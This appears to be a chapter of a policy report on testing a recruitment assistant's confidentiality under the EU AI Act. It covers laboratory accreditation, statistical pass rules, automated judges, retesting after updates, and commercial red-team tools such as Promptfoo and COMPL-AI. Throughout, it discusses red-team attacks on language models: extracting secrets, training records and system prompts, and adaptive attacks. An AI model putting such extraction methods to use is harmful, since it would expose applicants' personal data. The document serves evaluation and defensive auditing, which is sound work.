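Advertising can blur this distinction. When the testing company DEKRA (2025) received US accreditation to certify to ISO/IEC 42001, it correctly described its task as assessing organisations' "AI governance programs". But it also said certification helps customers demonstrate safe and secure AI "from design through deployment", which an employer could easily take to mean that DEKRA had tested the product.

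The first of the AI Act's own standards to appear is also about organisations. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that a quality management standard came out in October 2026 and that the rest were still in development. The CEN-CENELEC draft is for organisations that provide AI systems, and an annex matches its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has therefore already done some of the work on quality management, but it still has to show that its assistant protects confidential information.

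### What ISO/IEC 17025 requires of a test method

Suppose the hiring company pays an accredited laboratory to run the suite of 500 attacks with a pass mark of 495. ISO/IEC 17025 sets requirements for how the laboratory does this. Most of them make sense for a language model, although some are harder to meet than they would be for a physical product such as a kettle.

The laboratory has to define the scope of its testing, meaning what it measures and on what kind of object. "The share of prompts in version 3 of this suite that obtain a planted secret from a text assistant" is specific enough, while "confidentiality of AI systems" is too vague. The laboratory also has to identify the item it tested, which for the assistant means the model version, the system prompt, the filters and the connected files. A laboratory that records all this should notice if the store of applicants' files is missing.

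A laboratory that invents a method or modifies a standard one must validate it by producing evidence that the method is adequate for its intended use. It can compare the results with known reference values, another method's results or other laboratories' results. For a test suite, the laboratory could build copies of an assistant with known faults and check whether the suite detects the faults. A laboratory that uses a published standard method unchanged only has to verify that it can carry out the method properly.

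**Measurement uncertainty.** Language models vary their answers, so the score varies too. Suppose each of the 500 attacks has a 1% chance of succeeding whenever someone sends it. On average five succeed, which is exactly the number that the pass mark allows. The chance of a pass is

P(X ≤ 5) ≈ 0.616, where X follows a binomial distribution with n = 500 and p = 0.01

Even if two laboratories each run the suite once without making a mistake, the chance that one passes the assistant and the other fails it is 2 × 0.616 × 0.384, or about 47%.

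Under ISO/IEC 17025, a decision rule specifies how the laboratory allows for uncertainty when it reports a pass or a fail. A strict rule might require the 95% upper bound on the success rate to be below 1%. With 500 attempts, the assistant would then pass only if at most one attack succeeded, because the bound is just under 1% after one success and about 1.3% after two. A lenient rule would ignore the uncertainty and accept five successes. Unless the law or the test standard prescribes a rule, the laboratory agrees one with its customer, so two accredited laboratories can apply the same pass mark very differently. A harmonised standard that sets a pass mark should therefore also set the decision rule.

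**Control of software.** The laboratory must validate the software that handles its data and control changes to it. A note in the standard lets laboratories treat off-the-shelf commercial software as sufficiently validated if they use it within its designed range. This is reasonable for a spreadsheet but much too lenient for an automated judge, which is a language model used to classify whether each answer discloses a secret.

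Suppose seven attacks succeed, so the assistant should fail, but the judge misses 30% of disclosures because the assistant paraphrases them. The assistant fails only if the judge catches at least six of the seven. If the judge's misses are independent and it raises no false alarms, the assistant passes 67% of the time.

The laboratory can correct for this by having people label a sample of answers. If r is the rate of disclosure that the judge reports, d the share of real disclosures it catches and f the share of harmless answers it wrongly flags, then

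estimated true rate = (r − f) / (d − f)

With r = 1%, d = 70% and f = 0, the estimate is 1.4%, or seven attacks out of 500. But d and f are measured on the labelled sample, and a judge that is accurate with one assistant's style may be less accurate with another's. The laboratory also has to stop the judge's developer from updating the model during a series of tests.

To be accredited, a laboratory must specify what its staff need to know and monitor their work. Running a fixed test suite takes less skill than inventing attacks, but staff still have to notice when a run goes wrong. For example, if the connection to the assistant fails and every prompt returns an error message, a scoring program that searches the responses for secrets will find none and report a perfect result.

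Where possible, laboratories test the same item and compare their results to reveal whether one has a systematic error. When they test the assistant, they should compare success rates over many runs, because single verdicts near the pass mark often disagree by chance. They also need identical copies of the assistant, which the hiring company can't guarantee if it doesn't control the underlying model.

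A good laboratory can meet all these requirements. Accreditation is therefore decent evidence that a laboratory can run a test suite competently, and far better evidence than the provider's own assurance.

### An accurate answer to a narrow question

A laboratory accredited to test for lead can measure the lead in a well correctly, and deserve its accreditation, even if the water is contaminated with arsenic. Similarly, an accredited laboratory that ran only the fixed attacks Nasr and colleagues used on GPT-5 Mini would have correctly reported an attack success rate of 0%, even though the adaptive search then broke the same model.

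Under the validation requirement, a method must be adequate for its intended use. Whether this prevents an accredited laboratory from offering a suite that fails to predict attacks depends on how the laboratory describes that use. If the stated use is to measure the success rate of 500 listed prompts, the laboratory can validate the method without considering any other prompt. To claim that the suite establishes resistance to attackers, it would have to compare the suite's results with those of adaptive tests, and on the evidence from GPT-5 Mini, a suite of that kind would fail validation. A laboratory that wants accreditation therefore has good reason to choose the narrower description. If a standards body publishes the suite as a standard method, the laboratory no longer has to validate it, and the standard's writers become responsible for showing that the suite predicts anything.

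*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes testing from auditing. Tests yield observations under particular conditions, while an auditor has to judge whether the evidence is adequate for the claim. The researchers reviewed 74 publications, derived 43 requirements for an auditing framework and put them to 128 practitioners, who added one about external components and suppliers. For the hiring company, the obvious external component is the general-purpose model. The paper concludes that auditors can't rely on a single fixed procedure, because the claim, the system and the evidence differ from case to case.

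What an auditor can check also depends on their access. Some auditors can only send queries, some can inspect the model's parameters, and some can also read the code, the documentation and the developer's internal test results. An auditor who can only send queries cannot check the hiring company's access rules directly. The study is about robustness, and nobody has yet tried its requirements in real audits, but the distinction between levels of access applies just as well to confidentiality.

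### Why Annex VII needs a product certifier

Under Annex VII of the AI Act, the procedure that involves a notified body, the assessor has to do more than test. EA publishes a list of "preferred standards", which recommends the accreditation standard for each legal procedure. The list isn't binding, but it keeps national accreditation bodies from each going their own way. For Annex VII it names ISO/IEC 17065, because the procedure "is based on more than just a QMS audit" and includes the technical documentation. (QMS stands for quality management system.)

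Jacobs and colleagues agree with the choice. A body accredited only for management systems can't assess the technology, and an inspection body can't assess a quality management system. EA does prefer ISO/IEC 17021-1 for some procedures in other product laws, but there it also requires auditors to know the product well enough to make professional judgements about it.

Jacobs and colleagues argue for examining both the system and the organisation because testing has limits. A system that keeps learning may change after the test, and a black-box system may behave in ways that no test revealed, so safety also depends on how the organisation responds. Examining the organisation alone is no better, because written procedures don't show whether staff follow them or whether the system meets the requirements. They therefore also want surveillance to continue while the system is in use.

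The original AI Act let some regulated products through without any examination of the provider's quality management. The Commission's proposed amendment would have closed that gap, but it would also have made testing or inspecting the system itself optional in some cases. The European Union's final amendment fixes both problems for regulated products by requiring the assessor to examine the system and the quality management, and to keep the quality management under surveillance.

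The DAkkS staff who make this argument write in a personal capacity, but they have an interest in it because DAkkS would get more work if more AI systems needed accredited assessors. The argument is still sound, and it applies well to the hiring assistant. The assistant's access rules may be correct on the day of the test but fail a month later if nobody is responsible for updating them when a recruiter changes teams.

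The law does not require any of this of the hiring company. Under internal control, the company needs no accredited laboratory, certifier or outside surveillance of its quality management system. It may let the engineers who built the assistant run the suite, score it and sign the report. The fourth premise therefore holds for recruitment systems only if the provider voluntarily satisfies it.

### Assessors available in late 2026

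Accreditation alone doesn't make a company a notified body. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur explains in *Notification* that a national authority also has to verify the body, designate it and inform the Commission and the other member states. The rules for this have applied since August 2025.

In March 2026 DEKRA (2026) announced that the Dutch accreditation council had accredited it for three kinds of biometric AI: remote biometric systems, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation. Two weeks later BSI (2026), the British standards and certification company, announced a temporary accreditation from the same council for the same three kinds. Neither company announced a designation. DEKRA describes itself as a certification body in its headline, and one of its executives calls it a laboratory, although ISO/IEC treats these as different jobs with different standards.

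A notified body's designation will also have a scope. *Annex XIV*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, is a new annex to the AI Act that lists codes for types of AI system, and authorities use these codes to specify what each notified body may assess. A provider still can't tell from a code whether the body's staff are good at extracting secrets from that type of system.

Notified bodies that already work under a product law, such as the one on medical devices, may also assess the AI in those products if an authority has checked their independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Allowing existing bodies to do this work should prevent a shortage of assessors at first, but experience with pacemakers or lifts does not guarantee skill with language models. The Commission plans to issue guidelines on the competences that AI assessors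 need, according to IPEX, a website where EU parliaments exchange documents.

Britain has started with the people who assess AI rather than with laboratories. The government's 2025 roadmap for AI assurance proposed a consortium to write a code of ethics and a skills framework for these assessors, as steps towards a recognised profession. In the United States, the Illinois audit law and the White House accord both create demand for AI auditors. The VET AI Act, a 2024 Senate bill, proposed that NIST write voluntary guidelines for outside AI assessors. NIST already has a programme for accrediting laboratories, including those that test cryptographic modules, and the country could use it to accredit AI testers once it has decided what they should be able to do.

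### Who pays the assessor

Providers usually choose and pay their assessor, so a laboratory that fails too many products may lose customers to a more lenient one. The amended AI Act reduces this incentive only slightly. Where a notified body acts on the Commission's behalf, the Commission can withdraw the work if the body does it badly, but the provider still pays the body directly.

The best evidence on this problem comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran an experiment there with the state regulator. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, but according to independent measurements, 59% did. Many of the readings the auditors reported were just below the limit.

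The researchers changed the rules for a random group of plants. The regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, other engineers repeated some of the measurements, and auditors later earned bonuses for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report a violation as compliance, and the plants reduced their pollution. Because the researchers introduced the changes together, the results don't show how much the source of the payment mattered by itself.

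Accreditation and liability give assessors real incentives to report honestly. An accreditation body can suspend a laboratory that bends its results, and the laboratory would then lose far more business than one customer provides. Article 31 of the AI Act bans notified bodies from advising the providers they assess and requires them to carry liability insurance. The Act also provides for fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. But such incentives can fail when results are rarely checked. The auditors in Gujarat also held official certification that they could lose, yet most of their false readings went unpunished because hardly anyone checked them.

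Liability can also take years to establish. The French company PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone, although a notified body, TÜV Rheinland, had certified its quality system. The auditors announced their visits, and PIP hid the evidence before they arrived. The fraud came to light in 2010. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits or examine the implants, though it had to act on signs of trouble. German judges rejected a patient's claim, while a French appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. EU medical devices law now requires unannounced visits to manufacturers.

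Fixed suites are easier to check than adaptive tests, because a second laboratory can rerun one cheaply and compare the rates. An authority could collect fees from providers, assign accredited laboratories at random and have another laboratory repeat, say, one test in ten. These reruns would catch a laboratory that falsified its score, but they would not reveal that the suite itself was useless. To check a clean result from an adaptive test, the authority would have to read the tester's logs or give the same system to a second team.

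### Accrediting skill in adaptive testing

Adaptive testing depends on the tester's skill much more than running a fixed list of tests does, and skill is harder to attest. Hofer and colleagues' results depended heavily on which model did the attacking, even with the same method. An accreditation body that checked only whether a laboratory followed its written procedure would miss that difference.

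One possibility is to examine individual testers. CREST, an industry body, already certifies penetration testers through practical exams in which they break into prepared systems. A similar exam for people who test language models would be fairly easy to set up, but a laboratory can employ a certified expert and let a trainee do the work.

A better option would be to test whole laboratories on planted faults. The organiser builds ten versions of an assistant, each with one hidden weakness, and gives every laboratory the same number of days to test them. Suppose a strong laboratory has an 80% chance of finding each weakness, a weak one has a 40% chance, and seven finds are enough to qualify. If the finds are independent, the strong laboratory qualifies 88% of the time and the weak one about 5%. The organiser should add a version without a planted weakness, to expose laboratories that report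 disclosures that never happened. It also has to build new versions for each round, for the same reason that vendors have to keep their test questions secret. A high score is weaker evidence about entirely new attacks, because it only shows that a laboratory can find the sort of fault the organiser thought to plant.

An accreditation body may not have the expertise to judge such a trial, but it can work with an authority that does. Under the EU's Common Criteria scheme, a laboratory needs both accreditation and authorisation from the national cybersecurity authority to evaluate products at the "high" level. For the Cyber Resilience Act, Germany's accreditation body, DAkkS, requires applicants to agree the scope of their accreditation in a session with the Federal Office for Information Security. A government AI security institute could fill the same role for adaptive testing of language models.

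The scope would also have to let laboratories change their attacks. Accreditation bodies can already grant a flexible scope, which lets a laboratory change its methods within agreed limits without asking first. CLR Labs' accreditation is a useful precedent, because the standards for testing with fake fingerprints and faces describe how to test and report, but the laboratory still has to make convincing fakes. For a language-model laboratory, the agreed limits should cover the attacking model as well as the staff. A laboratory that switches to a cheaper attacking model should have to repeat the trial on planted faults.

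## How long an assessment stays valid

Even a competent laboratory can only report on the assistant it tested, and the company will keep changing the assistant afterward. The fifth premise is that a pass remains valid after the test date.

### Three ways a true result becomes false

| What changes | Example | Can a rerun of the same suite detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| The system | An engineer edits the system prompt, or a supplier replaces the underlying model | Yes, if the change makes a listed attack succeed |
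| Its surroundings | An employer connects the assistant to recruiters' email, or gives accounts to contractors | Only if the rerun includes the new connection or users and a listed attack exploits them |
| What attackers know | Researchers publish a new way to extract training records | No |

A suite is most useful after a change to the system. If someone deletes the instruction that stopped the assistant from repeating home addresses, an old attack may work again, and an automated rerun can show this within minutes.

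Changes in a system's surroundings are easier to miss. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, gives the example of a hospital where one AI system rates each patient's surgical risk and another uses the rating to set its alarm thresholds. If the first system's provider recalibrates it to be more accurate for elderly patients, the second may perform worse, although nobody has changed it. Similarly, a laboratory that reruns the suite on its own copy of the hiring assistant won't notice that an employer has connected the deployed one to a mailbox.

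When only the attackers' knowledge has changed, the same attacks on the same system will produce the same score, apart from chance, so rerunning the suite more often won't detect the change.

### Changes that require a new assessment

Under Article 43(4) of the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines this as a change made after the system enters the market that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alters the intended purpose. The 2026 amending regulation left both provisions unchanged.

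Because the definition depends on the effect of a change, the company may have to test the new version to find out whether the law requires a new assessment. A new failure on the suite is good evidence that the change has affected compliance, but compliance may have been affected even if the score stays the same.

CERRE cites the Blue Guide, the European Commission's handbook on product rules, under which a manufacturer reassessing a modified product need not repeat tests on aspects that the modification did not affect. This probably saves less work for a language model than for a machine, because it is hard to tell which behaviours have stayed the same in a new model.

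One of CERRE's examples is close to the hiring assistant. A retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs, then also uses it for internal promotions, feeds it performance reviews and adds analysis of candidates' videos. CERRE considers this likely to be a substantial modification, if the initial assessment did not anticipate it. It finds four smaller changes harder to classify:

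- The retailer uses the system for all its vacancies.
- The retailer retrains the model on the latest twelve months of applications.
- The retailer changes the scoring weights through the vendor's own settings page.
- The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version.

Some of these changes affect confidentiality more than others. New scoring weights may make the ranking less fair but should have little effect on what the system discloses. Retraining puts new people's records into the model, so it warrants a new disclosure test even if the ranking is as accurate as before.

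Providers can plan for changes. Article 43(4) exempts changes to a system that continues to learn, if the provider determined the changes and their effect on performance at the initial assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. The definition in Article 3(23) also excludes foreseen or planned changes to other high-risk systems. But a provider that plans only to "adopt the supplier's new versions as they appear" has foreseen the update, not its effect on disclosure. A better plan would specify the tests each new version must pass, the limits it must stay within, and what the provider will do if a version fails.

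CERRE points out that providers can choose how broadly to define the initial assessment. A broad definition makes later updates easier, but the evidence must then support every version the plan allows, and a test suite result covers only the version tested.

Small changes can also add up. Suppose the attack success rate starts at 1% and each of twelve monthly updates raises it by a tenth. After a year, the rate is about 3.1% (1.1^12 ≈ 3.14). The first update would raise the expected number of successes in a suite of 500 attacks from 5 to 5.5, a difference that a single run can't distinguish from chance. The company should therefore compare each new version with the one it originally assessed as well as with the previous one.

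CERRE wants routine updates to stay outside the rule on substantial modifications, so that providers aren't afraid to improve their systems. It also suggests that the AI Office consider a periodic check on whether a series of small updates amounts to a substantial modification. This check would fix the most obvious weakness of a narrow rule, which is that small updates can add up to a large change without triggering it. Companies that update AI products often would benefit from a narrow rule, and Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the companies that supported or contributed to CERRE's series.

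### Certificates, surveillance and monitoring

Article 44 limits certificates from notified bodies to four years for the sensitive uses in Annex III and five years for products under the laws in Annex I. The notified body can extend a certificate for further periods of the same length after a reassessment. If it finds in the meantime that the system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate, unless the provider corrects the problem by a deadline the body sets.

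Four years is a long time for a language model's certificate to stay valid. One that expired in December 2026 would date from December 2022, when ChatGPT was a few weeks old.

Annex VII therefore provides for checks before a certificate expires. A provider must tell the notified body about changes that could affect compliance, and the body decides whether they need a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. Under point 5, the body periodically audits the quality management system and may retest the AI system as part of those audits. The 2026 regulation extended point 5 to regulated products but did not amend Article 44 or Annex VII itself.

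The hiring assistant gets none of this outside review. Jacobs and colleagues point out that Annex VI requires only a one-time assessment of the quality management system and monitoring plans, with no equivalent of point 5. The company's declaration of conformity has no expiry date, and there is no certificate to suspend. A national authority can still order the company to correct or withdraw the assistant.

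The company does have to monitor the assistant itself. Article 72(2), reproduced in Springlex's *Post-market monitoring by providers* (2024), requires providers to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. The data must let them evaluate whether the system still complies.

The 2026 regulation weakened Article 72(3), which originally required the Commission to set the contents of the monitoring plan in a binding act. The new version, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, requires only guidance with a template by 2 September 2027, three months before the requirements start to apply to recruitment systems. The company will have considerable freedom to decide how much of its plan deals with confidentiality.

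### A new attack on an unchanged system

Suppose researchers publish a technique that makes fine-tuned models print their training records. The hiring company has changed nothing since its assistant passed the suite. Does it have to reassess the assistant?

Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment when an AI system is substantially modified. Publishing a paper does not change the system, so it does not require a new assessment.

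Article 72 looks more promising, since the monitoring data may come from employers or "other sources", but the hiring company could argue that its monitoring duty doesn't extend to research papers. Article 3(25) defines post-market monitoring as collecting and reviewing experience from the use of systems that the provider has placed on the market, and a paper about another company's model is not clearly such experience.

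Article 9 is a stronger basis because it requires continuous risk management throughout the system's lifecycle, with regular review, and covers known and reasonably foreseeable risks. A published technique is a known risk, at least once a careful provider would have heard of it. Article 15 also requires an appropriate level of cybersecurity throughout the lifecycle, which depends partly on the state of the art, and that now includes the new technique. So the company should at least work out whether the technique threatens its assistant. In practice that usually means trying it, although Article 9(8) expressly requires testing only before a system goes on the market.

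If the technique works, or the company has another reason to think that the assistant no longer complies, Article 20 requires the company to immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall the assistant, as appropriate. The 2026 regulation did not amend Articles 9, 15 or 20.

The Act is therefore best read as requiring the company to re-examine the risk, mainly under Article 9, and to act under Article 20 if it finds a problem, but not to repeat the formal conformity assessment. The Act sets no deadline for the re-examination, and under internal control no outsider checks that it happens. The GDPR also requires the company to test its security measures regularly, which gives it another reason to re-examine the risk, whether or not the assistant has changed.

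These rules can discourage repairs, because leaving the assistant alone never counts as a substantial modification, while adding a filter or retraining the model might. The incentive to leave it alone is stronger if the system is exempt because it went on sale before December 2027, since a significant design change would end the exemption. The Commission's draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act offers a sensible way to decide which changes are substantial. According to CERRE, the factors include whether an update opens up new ways to attack the product or changes how likely or harmful a known risk is. A filter that only blocks the new technique should usually count as routine, but retraining the whole model may not.

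The future harmonised standard could settle some of this. The part of CEN-CENELEC's draft on verification and testing has a clause headed "Life cycle triggers", so the drafters evidently expected testing to happen more than once. The heading doesn't show whether a newly published attack is one of the triggers. An annex also has a heading on the evolution of threats, but that annex contains only guidance.

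### How other schemes keep results current

| Scheme | Calendar triggers | Event triggers |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Annex VI | None | Substantial modification |
| AI Act, Annex VII | Certificate lasts up to four years for Annex III uses; periodic audits | A change that could affect compliance |
| EUCC | Certificate lasts up to five years, or longer with a national authority's approval | A product change, a possible vulnerability, or new threats to an unchanged product |
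| FIPS 140-3 | Validation normally lasts five years | A change to the module, or NIST's withdrawal of an algorithm |
| Payment cards | Scans at least every three months, penetration tests at least every twelve | A significant change to the business's systems |
| Threat-led tests of banks | At least every three years | The authority can adjust the interval to the bank's risks |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Regular tests during the support period, which is normally at least five years | Discovery of a vulnerability, or a substantial modification |

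EUCC, the EU's Common Criteria scheme, has an explicit procedure for when threats change but the product doesn't, a case the AI Act handles indirectly. A laboratory can reassess the product, reusing the earlier results that still apply and concentrating on the vulnerability analysis. A certificate holder that learns of a possible vulnerability must analyse its impact, including the attack potential needed to exploit it. If the vulnerability probably affects the product's conformity, the holder reports it to the certification body and proposes a remedy.

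The certification body then reviews the certificate and may confirm it, withdraw it, or replace it with a new one that has a different scope or end date. It can also suspend the certificate for up to 42 days, which gives the holder time to fix the problem and alerts buyers to it. A national authority can extend the suspension to a year in total.

FIPS 140-3 shows the drawback of tying a result to an exact version. When a manufacturer fixes a security flaw in a validated module, the repaired module is no longer the one the laboratory tested. Until the manufacturer gets the repair validated, a government agency may have to choose between a validated module with a known flaw and a repaired one that isn't validated. Five years after validating a module, NIST moves it to a historical list. Agencies shouldn't buy it for new systems, but they may keep using it in existing ones if they accept the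 risk. NIST can also revoke a validation, after which agencies may not rely on the module at all.

The Cyber Resilience Act relies more on continuing work by the manufacturer than on certificates. The manufacturer must look for vulnerabilities throughout the support period, fix them without delay and distribute security updates. If it learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability, it must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. These reporting duties have applied since September 2026, and most of the rest of the Act will apply from December 2027.

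The duty to fix vulnerabilities applies even if the product hasn't changed, so it would cover the newly published extraction technique if that technique works on a product under the Act. Proper vulnerability handling is also one of the conditions for using this Act to satisfy the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. According to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*, the first of more than 30 planned standards appeared on 18 November 2026. That standard sets out general principles for managing cybersecurity from design to decommissioning, including for cloud services that support a product's functions.

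### When a supplier updates the underlying model

If the supplier replaces the hiring company's general-purpose model but keeps the same name, the assessment of the assistant could become outdated without the company knowing.

Few researchers have measured how disclosure changes between versions of the same product. In the closest evidence, an experiment by Noor and colleagues, base models fine-tuned on the same data disclosed very different shares of the planted secrets. These were small models from different developers, so a supplier's update may have a smaller effect. Successive versions can also behave alike, as Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash did in Kurakin and colleagues' prompt injection tests. The two were about equally vulnerable, though those tests did not measure disclosure. The company can't infer the size of the change in disclosure from the version number, so it has to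 measure it.

Updates can also create a risk that a suite testing one version at a time would miss. In 2020, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues showed that an attacker who compares two versions of a language model can learn about the data added between them. If the company retrains its assistant every month, a competitor with access to both versions might discover something about that month's new applicants.

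Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues found in 2022 that removing the most exposed records from an image classifier's training data and retraining it exposed other records that had seemed safe. If the same happens with language models, a company that deletes some applicants' records and retrains the assistant needs to audit the records that remain.

The company can reduce the problem through its contract with the supplier. Article 25(4), as amended in 2026, requires both parties to specify in writing the information, technical access and other help that the company needs to comply. The amendment also introduced fines for breaching this duty. The article doesn't cover notice of updates, so the company should ask for it, along with the right to stay on a fixed version while it tests the next one. A small company may not have enough bargaining power to get these terms. It could instead run an open-weight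 model itself, which prevents unannounced updates but makes the company responsible for securing the model's parameters.

When a new version arrives, the company could proceed as follows:

1. Keep the old version in service and fine-tune the new one separately, with fresh canaries in the training data.
2. Run the suite several times on both versions and compare the success rates.
3. Audit the canaries, and have a specialist attack the new version adaptively.
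4. Decide whether the change is a substantial modification and record the reasons.
5. Switch a few customers first, watch for unusual disclosures, and keep the old version ready in case of trouble.

The fourth step must come before the fifth because, if the change is a substantial modification, the company must complete the new conformity assessment before supplying the new version to any customer.

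### Choosing the triggers

A sensible schedule matches the effort to the change.

| Trigger | Response | Specialist's time |
|---|---|---|
| A small change to the prompt, filters or settings | Rerun the suite and compare the result with the originally assessed version | None, if automated |
| A new base model or new fine-tuning | Suite, canary audit and adaptive test | 2 days |
| A new data source, tool or group of users | Review the access rules and attack the new route | 2 days |
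| A newly published attack that might apply | Try it within a week | 1 day |
| A suspected disclosure | Contain it immediately, find the cause and test the repair | As long as it takes |
| A year since the last full test | Full adaptive test with new attacks | 10 days |

Suppose that in a typical year the company makes 50 small changes, updates the model four times, adds two connections and learns of six relevant attacks. The schedule would then take 28 days of a specialist's time, not counting suspected disclosures, and cost €42,000 at an assumed €1,500 a day. If each of these 62 events triggered a full ten-day test, the company would need 620 days, or €930,000. It would probably make fewer changes as a result, including fewer security fixes.

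Too few triggers leave flaws in place for longer. If a company tests every T months and each test has an independent chance q of catching a given flaw, the flaw remains undetected for an average of

T × (1/q − 1/2) months

If an annual test catches 80% of flaws, a flaw remains for nine months on average, compared with eighteen months if the test catches half. Testing right after each model update shortens this time for flaws that the update introduced.

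The formula doesn't work for a fixed suite, because the suite's chances of catching a flaw are not independent from one run to the next. If a listed attack reliably exploits the flaw, running the suite daily instead of yearly reduces the average delay in catching it from six months to half a day, but if no listed attack exploits it, every run will miss it.

A small company may find even €42,000 too much. It could save money by updating the model twice a year instead of four times, as long as it still installs urgent security fixes, but it would then wait longer for any improvements in the supplier's defences.

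## What commercial test suites can show, and what must be added

A company that can't pay for 28 days of a specialist's time can still download a free test tool such as Promptfoo, an open-source program that attacks applications built on language models and reports which attacks succeeded. Its founders, Webster and D'Angelo, write in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that more than 350,000 developers have used it. Promptfoo sells no certificate, but it groups its tests into "presets" named after laws, including the AI Act and the GDPR.

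### Promptfoo's legal presets

The preset described in Promptfoo's *EU AI Act* covers Article 5, which bans certain practices, and Annex III, which lists the high-risk uses. It has no tests for Article 15, which sets the cybersecurity requirement. Annex III contains no technical requirements, so a test "for Annex III" is a test for a type of application.

The preset runs three tests for employment systems such as the hiring assistant, and only one concerns disclosure. It checks whether the assistant reveals personal data when asked for it directly. The other two check whether the assistant impersonates people or organisations and whether it goes along with a user's false assumptions.

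The same tool has much more suitable tests. Promptfoo's *Red Team Plugins* lists 157 tests. Some check whether a user can extract the system prompt, carry information from one user's session into another's, retrieve documents from the store the model searches, or bypass role-based access rules. All of these would suit the hiring assistant, but the employment preset includes none of them. A company that chooses tests by legal label therefore examines its system less thoroughly than one that selects them from the full list.

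Some of the labels fit their tests poorly. For the ban on live facial recognition in public places, the preset runs tests that try to obtain personal data. These tests may reveal that a chatbot gives out phone numbers, but they can't show whether a system identifies faces in a crowd.

Promptfoo's *Data Protection Testing* describes a more useful preset, which maps tests to seven articles of the GDPR. One is Article 15, which is the GDPR's right of access to one's own data, not the AI Act's article on cybersecurity. A buyer who sees "Article 15: passed" in a report should check which law it refers to. The Article 15 tests look for ways to reach other people's records. The Article 32 tests, on security, try injected database commands, debugging functions and forbidden actions, and the Article 25 tests include extraction of the system prompt. The full preset would try most of the obvious routes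 to applicants' files.

Promptfoo is weaker on deletion. It acknowledges that training data may persist in a model's parameters after someone has asked for it to be erased, but its tests for Article 17 can only check whether the data appears in an answer. A clean result therefore doesn't show that the data has been removed from the model.

The company's marketing makes stronger claims than its documentation. Sauter's *Leveraging Promptfoo for EU AI Act Compliance* says readers can test against the Act's "cybersecurity, accuracy, and robustness controls". This is loosely true, since some of the 157 tests bear on cybersecurity. But the data-protection page states that its preset "does not certify legal compliance", and the AI Act page lists risk management, technical documentation, human oversight and monitoring among the duties that remain after testing. A provider who treats a pass as the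 whole assessment is therefore claiming more than the documentation does.

### Generated attacks and automated judges

Most of Promptfoo's tests are not fixed. A model writes the attacks to suit a description of the application, and the user can add strategies, such as one that rewrites a failed prompt and tries again. Eleven of the plugins instead use existing collections of prompts from research and other public sources.

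A company can turn generated attacks into a fixed suite by saving and rerunning them. Generating new attacks each time tests more wordings, but a change in the score may then come from the prompts rather than the assistant. It is worth doing both and reporting the scores separately.

A second model judges the answers against a written instruction. One sample instruction in the documentation requires it to fail any answer that directly provides personal data, even to someone who asks for a copy of their own data. That is reasonable for a public chatbot that can't verify who is asking. But the hiring assistant would fail under the same instruction for showing a recruiter the CV of a candidate for a vacancy she is handling, so the company has to write the employer's access rules into the instruction.

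### COMPL-AI and other suites

COMPL-AI is closer to a fixed suite. INSAIT (2024), a Bulgarian research institute, built it from 27 existing benchmarks with ETH Zurich and the start-up LatticeFlow AI. *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024) translates the Act's legal requirements into technical ones, assigns benchmarks to them, and reports results for 12 language models. Because COMPL-AI tests models, the hiring company could use it to learn something about the general-purpose model under its assistant, but nothing about the applicants' files or who can access them.

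COMPL-AI's code repository lists two benchmarks under "Cyberattack Resilience". They measure whether an attacker can divert a model from its instructions and whether the model follows stated rules. Both matter for confidentiality, since a rule may be to keep a secret, but neither measures how much training data the model leaks. INSAIT concedes that user privacy remains difficult to benchmark, and the framework's paper finds critical shortcomings in both the benchmarks and the models.

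A spokesperson for the European Commission welcomed COMPL-AI as a first step in translating the Act into technical requirements, but this does not amount to official recognition. *Does Your Model Comply With the AI Act?* points out that the framework is unofficial and that LatticeFlow has no legal standing to interpret the Act.

A newer product, LatticeFlow AI's AI Atlas, does refer to Article 15 of the AI Act by name, but this gives its results no legal force. AI Atlas is a registry that connects laws and standards to ready-made technical evaluations and updates them as the rules and the research change. Updating is good for security, but a provider who cites a result needs to record which version of the evaluations it ran.

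Developers also use two general toolkits, Nvidia's garak and Microsoft's PyRIT. Garak mostly sends prepared prompts, including some that check whether a model will complete passages from its training data, and scores many answers with simple programs. PyRIT mainly provides components for testers to combine, for example to have one model attack another over many turns while a third scores the replies. Both toolkits sort their tests by technical weakness and leave users to map them to legal requirements, which at least avoids misleading labels.

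Escape, a general scanner for web applications, makes the most ambitious legal claim. Its documentation states that, for the GDPR's requirement of regular testing, "the scan cadence itself is the evidence". A log of weekly scans is evidence that testing is regular, but the GDPR also requires the testing to evaluate whether the security measures work. Weekly scans don't meet that requirement if they look for the wrong faults.

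### Who owns the tests

OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March that it was buying Promptfoo and would build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, OpenAI's platform for workplace AI agents. Promptfoo's repository now describes the tool as part of OpenAI. The tool remains under the MIT licence, which lets anyone read, change and reuse the code, and Webster and D'Angelo have promised to keep supporting other companies' models.

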